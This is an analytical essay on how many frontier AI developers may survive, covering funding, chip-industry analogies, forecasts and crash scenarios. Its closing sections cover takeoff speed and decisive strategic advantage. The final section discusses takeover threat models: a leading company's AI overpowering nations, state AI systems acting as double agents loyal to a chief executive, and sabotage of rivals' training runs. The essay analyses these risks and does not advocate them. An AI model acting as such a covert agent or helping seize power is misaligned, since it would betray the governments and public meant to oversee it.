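| xAI | 2023 | Musk, venture investors, then SpaceX | Third on LMSYS in November 2024; 11 months | Lost key staff, became part of SpaceX |
| Alibaba | First Qwen model, 2023 | Its shopping and cloud businesses | 7 months | Still following |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Chinese investors, then the stock market | 7 months | Still following |
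| Moonshot | 2023 | Alibaba and other investors | 8 months | Still following |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | The hedge fund High-Flyer | 10 months | Still following, short of chips |
| 01.AI | 2023 | Alibaba and other investors | Close behind the top four in November 2024 | Gave up training the largest models in 2025 |
| Mistral | 2023 | Venture investors, then the chip-equipment maker ASML | No comparable recent score | Still training models, with far less money than the leaders |
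| Inflection | 2022 | Microsoft, Nvidia, private investors | Claimed in March 2024 to be close to GPT-4 | Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff in March 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | Venture investors | Never near it with a general model | Amazon hired its leaders in June 2024 |
| Character AI | 2021 | Andreessen Horowitz and others | Never near it with a general model | Google hired its founders in August 2024 |
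| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Nvidia, Alphabet, venture investors | No score | Still doing research |
| Reflection | 2024 | Nvidia, Sequoia and others | No score | Still a newcomer |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and others | No score | Sells a service for customising models |

Inflection, Adept and Character AI all dropped out of frontier development within five months of each other. In each case, a large cloud company hired the people it wanted and paid to license the technology, but didn't buy the start-up. All three start-ups survived under their old names, so a count of registered companies would not have shown their exits.

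Some smaller entrants had hoped to survive by specialising. Adept worked on models that operate software, Magic on models that could take in 100 million tokens at once, and Cohere on business uses such as searching a company's own documents. Chow argues that specialising gives little protection, because more compute has improved performance in all areas. Usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models, partly support this. In early 2025 different models led in different uses, with Claude ahead in programming and Gemini in translation, but all the leaders in Chow's list came from developers of general-purpose models.

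Two developers have caught up from a long way behind. In early 2024 Anthropic went from having no model better than the year-old GPT-4 to having the top model, and Google went from its embarrassment in 2022 to first place in 2025. Anthropic's jump is a poor guide to what a start-up could do now, because GPT-4's final training run had cost only about $40 million. Google's recovery is also a poor guide, because few companies can afford several years of falling short. Second Thoughts estimated in spring 2026 that Google had almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined.

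Meta may be a third case. Its first Llama model was clearly below the frontier when it was released in 2023, and Korinek and Vipra argue that giving it away was the only way for Meta to matter. Meta gave up little revenue by doing so, since it earns its money from advertising. Second Thoughts wrote that dysfunction and leadership changes had hurt Meta's AI work, and saw no obvious reason to expect a cutting-edge general-purpose model from it. Yet Meta's Muse Spark scored within a point of Google's best model in June, though both were about half a year behind the frontier.

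Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs" founded over two years, fewer than 35% of which had released a commercial product. They had raised a total of $23 billion, an average of about $800 million each, whereas OpenAI was on course to spend $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025 alone.

Safe Superintelligence has raised the most, about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that the Nvidia deal should let it expand its computing power tenfold within a year. It would still have far less than OpenAI, so it must be relying on a better method. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described a model that updates its own parameters while it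 reads, instead of staying fixed after training. The evidence was thin, mostly remarks by an investor and rumours about a secret test. If superintelligence does depend on an idea that the large developers have missed, a laboratory like this could succeed unexpectedly, because the lags in the table would not show that it was close.

### Backers and suppliers

The three frontier developers in autumn 2026 were Google, itself a cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic, start-ups that had taken billions from cloud companies. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. According to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $33 billion. DeepSeek, which started with a hedge fund's money, is the best example of a developer without such a backer, and it was ten months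 behind the frontier in June.

This doesn't prove that the backers made the difference, because cloud companies prefer to invest in laboratories that are already doing well. OpenAI, for example, had released GPT-1 before Microsoft's first investment in 2019. A rich backer also isn't enough on its own. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from a group that included Microsoft and Nvidia, but dropped out within a year. Still, no start-up has stayed within four months of the leader at today's costs without a cloud company's money.

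The stock market is now another source of capital. Anthropic's share offering in November was to raise $81.3 billion, far more than Amazon and Google had invested. Even so, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to its suppliers and partners, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom.

On paper, this leaves Anthropic very independent. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

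The commercial ties are much tighter. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, and the cloud companies take a fee and can see its prices. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may put their own computing needs first, and describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Such targets give Anthropic a reason to use scarce chips for paying customers when it might prefer to use them for research.

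A backer can have great influence over a laboratory without a vote on its board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Microsoft's chips and money made the threat believable, but Microsoft couldn't have brought him back if the staff had supported the board.

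In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) argues that such stakes and contracts "create the appearance of competition while allowing consolidation". That goes too far for Google and Anthropic, since both kept releasing competing models throughout the autumn. Google's stake in Anthropic also has little effect on Google's incentives. If Anthropic takes business that earned Google $100 in profit, Google gets back about $13 through its stake and still loses about $87. Amazon, which has no frontier model of its own, has more to gain from Anthropic's success than from holding it back.

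Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, mostly because of Anthropic. Second Thoughts reports that engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Claude to Google's own tools, and that several threatened to leave if the company made them switch. Google would therefore hurt itself by cutting Anthropic off, at least while it sees their rivalry as ordinary commercial competition. It might stop seeing the rivalry that way if it thought superintelligence was a few months away.

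Many laboratories also share investors. Sequoia Capital has invested in OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection, and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Character AI and Mistral. Chow suspects that this reflects indecision more than a belief that several laboratories will win. These stakes are small and don't merge the projects. Nvidia has a stronger position because it owns shares in several laboratories and also sells them chips that they can't easily get elsewhere.

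### Chip foundries and processors

People who expect the number of developers to fall often point to chip manufacturing. Chow counts 26 companies that could make chips at the 130-nanometre generation in the early 2000s and only three that could make 7-nanometre chips in 2020. Chow says TSMC is now alone at the frontier, with about 67% of the world market. The number of companies fell because of the cost of building factories. According to a rule of thumb known as Moore's second law, the price of a chip factory doubles every four years. The rise has slowed since the 1990s, but an advanced factory now costs $20 billion or more.

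AI costs have risen much faster. The cost of the largest training run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, or 33-fold in four years. Under Moore's second law, the cost of a chip factory would take 20 years to grow that much. Yet the number of AI developers near the top rose from one in 2023 to three in late 2026. If cost alone determined the outcome, AI should already have gone from 26 companies to three.

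Part of the reason is that a late AI developer can learn from the leader's published methods and even from its models' answers, while a chip maker can't learn how to run a 7-nanometre process by buying the chips. Also, Anthropic and OpenAI can rent computing power, whereas a company that wants to run a foundry has to build a factory. The most important reason, which may be temporary, is that investors have been willing to increase their spending as fast as costs have grown. If they stop, the foundry comparison will seem much more apt.

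A chipmaker can also leave the frontier and stay in business more easily than an AI developer can. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and still sells older kinds, because products such as a car's window controls don't need the newest processor. An AI developer that stopped improving its models would, within a year or so, have to compete with equally good ones that its customers can download for free.

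Chow's other example is the market for PC processors. IBM chose Intel's design for its first personal computer, and within ten years Intel had 80–90% of the market. AMD climbed to about 25% in the mid-2000s, was irrelevant again by 2015 and began to recover in the late 2010s. Intel lost its dominance only after stagnating for a decade. Chow concludes that a rival can gain ground with one good generation of products, but an incumbent's scale lets it recover.

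An AI leader has less protection from rivals than Intel had. PC owners had software that ran only on Intel's design, so any rival needed a licence to make compatible chips. Programmers can and do switch AI models, often by changing a few lines of code. The median model in Chow's OpenRouter data spent only three weeks among the five most used. Consumers switch less often, and Chow thinks the chatbot market could become a monopoly like web search.

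AMD's history also offers some encouragement for AI's second-placed companies. AMD got into the business partly because IBM wanted a second supplier, just as a company today might want a second model. AMD sold off its factories in 2009, so much of its later recovery relied on chips made by TSMC. It beat Intel, which owned its factories, but to do so it needed a supplier that wasn't also a competitor. Anthropic runs much of its work on chips from Google, which competes with it.

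### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2023 a leaked memo by Mistral, then a new company looking for investors, said that "an oligopoly is shaping up". OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else at the time, so the memo's forecast was better than a simple extrapolation, which would have pointed to a single leader. But the forecast was easy to get right because it gave no date or number of companies, and Mistral, which had little money, had a strong reason to tell investors there was still room for it. The oligopoly did form, but Mistral has not been part of it by any recent measure.

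In the first draft of their paper, from September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which a single model had a significant technological lead. By November 2024 they were describing "fierce competition", which they said was in stark contrast to the first draft. They counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4 and reported that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

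The figure of 16 needs some care. By then GPT-4 was 20 months old. On the LMSYS scale the probability that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is A's score minus B's. OpenAI's best model scored 1340 and the original GPT-4 scored 1186, so people would have preferred the newer one about 71% of the time. Beating GPT-4 in late 2024 was therefore no proof of being at the frontier. The top four (OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic) were much closer together, and even against the fourth the leader would have won only 58% of comparisons. Three of those four were still at the frontier two years later. That's a more stable group than one would expect from fierce competition among 16.

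Korinek and Vipra revised their account of the market as it stood in 2024 but kept the economic argument behind their first draft. They still expected economies of scale and scope to push the market towards concentration later, and that forecast has yet to be tested.

The economics blogger Noah Smith's view changed in the opposite direction, and faster. In December 2025, he wondered whether AI would become a vital business with low profits, like airlines or solar power. In January, he warned in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (2026) that OpenAI might lose its early lead, as Yahoo and BlackBerry did. By April, in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* (2026), he described a market that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to dominate, with Meta and xAI unable to keep up.

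By then, coding agents had begun to earn a great deal of money, and Smith had a new argument for why it would stay with the leaders. If attackers use the best available model to break into a bank's computers, the bank needs one at least as good to defend itself, so neither side can settle for something cheaper. The same could happen in trading or litigation, where a slightly better model can decide who wins. Buyers in such contests pay much more for a little extra quality, which leaves room for fewer firms under the model of quality competition described earlier.

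Smith warned that followers might still catch up and drive down profits, and part of that soon happened. In July, Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reported discounts of up to 75% on access to some models, and by October Google matched or beat the two giants on some tests. This doesn't refute the argument about security, which concerns what buyers will pay for the best model, whoever makes it. But Smith's three articles span less than five months, and the window used here to count frontier developers is four months. In periods this short, a single release can change the apparent number of competitors, and forecasters seem to give the latest release too much weight.

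### Two sets of scenarios

Chow expects the number of developers to depend on whether scaling (improving models by using more compute) continues to work, and does not predict a single outcome.

If models stop improving, open models catch up and the laboratories lose their advantage. Most of the profit then goes to whoever has the most popular products. If progress merely slows, for instance because reinforcement learning on one kind of task doesn't help with others, each laboratory specialises and several survive. If scaling continues all the way to AGI, every increase in spending brings a larger increase in revenue, so companies keep spending more until only a few can afford to continue. Chow thinks this last case is the most likely. If superintelligence follows, Chow expects even unremarkable laboratories to be enormously valuable but doubts that ideas like property and profit would still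 apply.

Chow's third case, in which "a few of the labs" survive, is an oligopoly in the sense used here, although Chow presents it as an alternative to one. It differs from the second case in that the survivors compete for the same customers instead of each having a field to itself. Since Chow wrote, in about early 2025, scaling has continued and spending has risen as predicted. The number of developers at the top hasn't fallen, though several laboratories further down have dropped out or been left behind.

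*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, December 2026) sorts the possible outcomes by how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Gahntz is mainly interested in who captures the profits, so the last column of this table is an inference from the paper's descriptions.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Developers at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many |
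| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large companies |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Many, each ahead in its own field |
| Big AI | No | High | A few very large companies |

Three of these resemble Chow's first three cases. The new one is Brent Crude AI, in which models are as alike as barrels of oil but cost so much to produce that only giant companies can make them. This may be hard to sustain, because no company could recover its development costs in a price war between identical products. Oil producers avoid this partly because each can pump only a limited amount, and a chip shortage could have a similar effect in AI.

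The market of late 2026 lies somewhere between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. The capital needed is high. Models are interchangeable for many jobs, as the discounts suggest, but Anthropic wouldn't have earned $17 billion in a quarter if its customers thought any model would do. Both scenarios lead to a few large developers, so the number of projects depends less on which one comes true than on whether capital requirements stay high.

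Gahntz argues that only Big AI justifies the valuations at which investors have bought into the leading laboratories, such as Anthropic's $1.5 trillion in November. If the market moves towards any of the other three outcomes, the laboratories could find it much harder to raise money, even if the technology keeps improving.

### What a financial crash would do

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* (Onwurah, 2026) makes a similar point about the early 2000s, when most internet infrastructure companies failed and a handful of others bought up potential rivals.

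A laboratory that signs contracts for years of computing power, expecting its sales to keep growing, could be unable to pay if sales disappoint and lenders refuse to help. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon come to at least $231 billion. If this happened to Anthropic, those two companies would be among its largest creditors, and both might like to own it. They could offer to cancel the debt in return for the staff and the models.

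Investors were nervous in November. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, noted that shares in the large cloud companies had fallen 27% from their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive. But investors were evidently still willing to pay for a leading laboratory, since Anthropic sold its shares that month at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed the day before pricing them.

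The dot-com crash supports Wheeler less than it first appears to. Onwurah names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and later Facebook as the companies that bought their rivals. Only Microsoft was rich when the crash came. Google was a small private company, Amazon's shares had lost more than 90% of their value, and Facebook didn't exist. So the crash did end in concentration, but mostly around companies that weren't yet dominant. The companies that lost the most had borrowed to build infrastructure. Today's dominant AI companies are doing the same, though they have other businesses to fall back on.

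Those companies might also be short of money when the chance to buy came. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, and a collapse in Anthropic's value would wipe out much of the profit that Amazon and Alphabet have reported on their stakes in it. Microsoft would be in the best position to buy.

Whether an acquisition reduces the number of projects also depends on the buyer. If Google bought Anthropic, the number of frontier developers would fall from three to two, but if Amazon or Microsoft did, it would stay at three, because neither has a frontier project of its own. The founders' votes would protect Anthropic from a hostile takeover, but they wouldn't stop a rival from hiring its staff, which is how Inflection, Adept and Character AI disappeared.

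A crash would also make entry cheaper. Bankrupt data-centre owners would sell or rent out their chips at a discount, and open-weight models would still be available to build on. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that these models could remain useful after a bust, as surplus railway lines and cables did, but doubts that the benefits would spread as widely as before. American buyers would be largely unable to acquire Chinese developers, who might close some of the gap while the leaders cut their spending.

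Governments could intervene too. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, interviewed in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), sees a crash as an opportunity for reform and wants lawmakers to prepare for it now. But a government that wants to stay ahead of China could easily do the opposite and approve any merger that keeps a failing laboratory going.

The clearest evidence against Wheeler would be a crash after which OpenAI and Anthropic still trained their own models under their own management, or new developers used cheap chips to reach the frontier. Evidence for Wheeler might be harder to recognise, because a laboratory that has lost its best people to a competitor can keep publishing models and appearing in the tables for some time.

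## Whether a lead becomes permanent once AI does the research

Frontier developers have stayed within months of one another while people did most of the research. The best argument for expecting a single superintelligence project is that a lead of a few months could become permanent once AI systems do the research.

The argument that a lead becomes permanent has five steps. First, AI systems learn to do AI research. Second, better systems do better research, so progress keeps speeding up, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Third, a lead of months grows into a huge gap in capability because so much progress happens each month. Fourth, the leader keeps its advances to itself. Fifth, it uses them to stop its rivals before they can catch up. All five steps have to hold, so if each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 33%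 chance.

### One project or an economy of projects

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself so fast that the rest of the world couldn't keep up.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are very good at improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

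The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

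Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because better software didn't give the team better brains, whereas an AI that improves itself becomes a better designer of AI. He also expected the gains to stay with the project that made them, because the AI projects of 2008 had incompatible designs and shared little beyond data and a few published algorithms.

Hanson replied that each earlier jump in growth had given those who started it a smaller advantage than the last. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and neighbours copying them, and the places where industry began gained only a modest advantage. Hanson attributed this trend mainly to information leaking more easily over time, and expected it to continue with AI.

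They also disagreed about the size of the jump. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was predicting that an AI could go from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week, which would mean growth of more than 20 orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of development first, and then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology. He thought his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

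Today's AI industry fits neither account well. Nobody builds frontier models in a basement, as Yudkowsky once pictured, and the barrier he saw to sharing skills between systems has mostly disappeared. Language models all read and write text, so DeepSeek could pass on much of R1's skill to Alibaba's models by training them on R1's answers. But Yudkowsky also doubted that AI would arrive as many specialists, each superhuman only in its own field, and the leading systems are general. Copying a leader's model this way also works only while the leader lets others query it.

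### How fast the takeoff would have to be

Bostrom framed the dispute largely as one about timing. The fifth chapter of his book, as summarised in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), compares the lag between projects with the length of the takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the first project finishes before the second begins its own takeoff. If the two takeoffs overlap, the first project may still finish decisively ahead, because progress accelerates during a takeoff and the first project reaches the fast late part while the second is still in the slow early part.

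Other factors affect the gap, including how quickly ideas spread and whether a government seizes the leader's gains. Bostrom also thought AI could solve a leader's loyalty problems, since an AI workforce might never leak secrets or defect.

In a dissent on the same page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread because a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world and earns more by selling what it has. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Budgets have grown since 2014, and OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute this year. By the same arithmetic, it would need a 200-fold gain, or somewhat more because the world economy has also grown.

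A commenter objected that the leader doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can control a strategic part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. That depends on the state still being stronger than the firm.

Christiano (2018) makes the case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already transform the economy and military power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that slow takeoff would mean growth of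 19% a year during the four-year doubling, compared with about 3% today.

Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently also by Christiano, raises this to 40–50% but puts nearly all of the fast cases close to the boundary with slow takeoff.

If Christiano is right, the first project to reach superintelligence will face competitors, armies and police forces that already use systems nearly as good, so it couldn't catch the world unprepared. It could still have a decisive lead, because "nearly as good" may mean months behind, and how much those months matter depends on how fast AI is progressing.

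### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic's published figures on how much of its own research is done by AI are all self-reported. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

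Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled this index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be entirely an artefact of these problems, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

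CORE-Bench, a public test, requires a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later. Reproducing research is easier than deciding what to research, so these results support only part of the claim that AI can do the whole job of research.

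The effect on speed is much smaller than the index might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but doesn't believe it is moving twice as fast as it otherwise would. That is compatible with the index. By Amdahl's law, if AI did a share f of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. With a share of 26%, it would go 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed, 90% to increase it tenfold, and 99% to increase it a hundredfold.

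This is rough, because Claude also saves time on work that it doesn't lead, and no work takes zero time. But it shows how progress could stay unspectacular until the last human steps disappear and then speed up greatly. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder. The same article describes a scenario in which people still control the direction but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. That would be a 100- to 1,000-fold gain per person, which covers Christiano's updated threshold. The gain per dollar would be far smaller, though, because the company would also have to pay for the chips.

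An outside review gives reason to be careful with these company estimates. METR (2026) examined the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that its conclusion wasn't adequately supported. One problem was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the report didn't account for the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

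*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, in which today's AI helps to make tomorrow's, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. AI has had feedback loops for a long time. Even full automation of research doesn't guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

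Suppose, for example, that every doubling of capability doubles the research the AI can do in a month, and that the first doubling takes four months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes three months and the third a little over two. Infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 16 months, so in practice something else, such as the supply of chips, would become the limit. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes five months and the third more than six, so progress slows down even though no human is involved. We can't tell from Anthropic's figures which case is closer to the truth, because its spending on compute was also growing fourfold a year.

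### What a lead of three months is worth

Suppose that capability doubles every d months and that the follower takes the same path as the leader, L months later. The leader is then

2^(L/d)

times ahead. If capability means the length of task a model can complete, d is now about four months, going by the growth of Epoch AI's index.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month | Every half-month |
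|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A three-month lead means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. At today's speed, the leader's model can finish nearly two days' work when the follower's can finish one day's. If the length of job that models can finish doubled every half-month, the leader's model could do about three months of work unaided while the follower's could still do only a day's, and the two would no longer be close competitors.

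But this arithmetic doesn't make the lead permanent. The follower reaches every level three months after the leader, so if progress runs into a limit, the gap closes three months after the leader gets there. The lead lasts only if the leader uses those three months to stop the follower, or if something else stops it, such as investors giving up.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

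Kokotajlo argues from military history that there have been several times since the Industrial Revolution when a power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. Using chess's Elo rating system, he guesses that the Germany of 1939 was 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, enough to win about 90% of the time. By this reasoning, if progress runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as 30 years did then, and if it runs 100 times faster, 0.3 years should be enough.

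The comparison with Germany is shaky. A country sent back to 1910 would lose the foreign trade that supplied its fuel and materials, so its tanks might run out of fuel before it had conquered much. An AI project with a brilliant weapon design would also depend on suppliers that can't yet make the parts.

Kokotajlo's own example also overstates how large the remaining lead is. A leading project starts a year ahead and its lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. He assumes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in that era, which makes six months equal to only five to 50 years. For a six-month lead to match a 30-year one, progress would have to be at least 60 times faster. A three-month lead would require progress 120 times faster, which is outside his assumed range.

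Kokotajlo thought the leader could keep its advances secret because leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. Investors could support a secretive project for years, as Google's parent company did when DeepMind was losing about $1 billion a year.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), explaining that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In his analogy, two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind (the lead in time). If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars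 equally, as research that everyone can use does in AI, the distance barely grows and the gap in seconds shrinks.

Suppose the follower is three months behind when the leader's research suddenly becomes ten times as fast, so that capability doubles every 12 days instead of every four months. A share h of each project's progress comes from its own secret discoveries and the rest from public ones. Public research speeds up for both projects at once, but the follower's secret research speeds up three months after the leader's. During those three months, the leader gains an extra 27h months of progress, measured at the old speed. The total gap is then 3 + 27h months at the old speed, which the follower can cover in a tenth of that time because its own research is now ten times as fast.

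| Share of progress kept secret | Lead in time | Leader's capability, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 days | 1.7 |
| 10% | 17 days | 2.7 |
| 30% | 33 days | 6.8 |
| 50% | 50 days | 17 |
| 100% | 3 months | 181 |

The lead in time shrinks in every row but the last, as Kokotajlo says, but the gap in capability grows in every row but the first. When a commenter asked him whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas, he replied "Maybe." His retraction is therefore less damaging than it looks if the outcome depends on how much better the leader's AI is, but more damaging if the leader needs time to build things.

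Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive advantage would probably follow if one company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. If the company kept all of that research secret and the rest were public, the 30% row would be the closest match. A roughly sevenfold advantage lasting about a month would be frightening, but it hardly seems enough to overpower everyone else. A larger initial lead or a greater speed-up would change this.

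### Chips, copying, theft and departures

The highest figure in the table, 181, assumes that better methods alone can speed up all progress. Chow estimates that half of the progress in the two years after GPT-4, counted in doublings, came from more physical compute. AI researchers could improve methods sooner than anyone could build new chip factories. If work on methods speeds up tenfold while compute grows at its old rate, total progress speeds up only 5.5 times, and a fully secret lead of three months makes the leader 17 times as capable instead of 181. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect, limited compute and slow automation of the wider economy because of regulations and the time it takes to build factories.

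The follower may also have more chips than the leader, and so improve faster. Suppose that the leader doubles its capability every month and a follower three months behind doubles every 24 days. The follower catches up after a year. By then the leader has doubled its capability 12 times, so the follower may have caught up too late to matter. Still, having the best model when the takeoff begins may matter less than having the most compute, which would favour a company like Google over a laboratory that has a better model but rents its compute.

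Secrecy makes it harder for followers such as Z.ai to copy the leader, but it also costs the leader money. In a very fast-growing economy, a project that sold its AI could reinvest the proceeds, while one that kept its AI secret would depend on backers who were getting poorer relative to everyone else. The leader could avoid part of this cost by selling its AI's answers without revealing its methods, as Google does with search.

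Theft is a more serious threat to a secretive leader. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major laboratories believe the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated their labs. The claim is second-hand, but those experts should know. A rival that steals a trained model closes most of the gap that day, then starts to fall behind again unless it has as many chips as the leader. If rivals steal a model every three months, the leader's advantage never grows much beyond three months of its own progress.

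Departing staff, by contrast, will probably matter less. A researcher who changes employers today may take the most important recent ideas to a competitor. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. If such agents someday make most of the discoveries, each person will know a smaller share of them, and a leader could need only a few people who know anything useful to a competitor.

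Rivals could also pool their research. Kokotajlo expects this to be hard because AI progress depends on rare talented people talking face to face, and adds that a successful coalition would simply be another project. That is a fair way to count projects, but a coalition that overtook the leader would still prevent the leader from taking over, even if the coalition became a monopoly itself.

### From a capability gap to control over others

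Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, applies the arithmetic of leads to today's companies. Cotra thinks that if AI speeds up AI research enormously, there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead will soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

She worries that if one company's AI were far better than all others, nobody else's AI could guard against it. People already need AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. The police and the army would therefore have to rely on the company they most need protection from. If that company's AI were loyal to its chief executive, the AI systems working for the state would in effect be double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

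The two routes need different kinds of lead. A developer with a three-month lead can't wait a year for a weapons factory, however good its designs are. It would have to use existing factories or attack without new hardware, for instance by sabotaging its rivals' training runs over the internet. Making a government dependent is slower but doesn't have to be finished within the three months, because a government that has handed over its security to the developer may find it hard to leave even after competitors catch up.

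Kokotajlo also expects a company to win over its government through lobbying and similar means rather than fight it. In the discussion he quotes, Christiano agrees that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, and that this could happen over ever shorter periods as progress accelerates, but he doubts that a company could do the same. They disagree less than it appears, because a company that controlled a major power would also have its factories and army.

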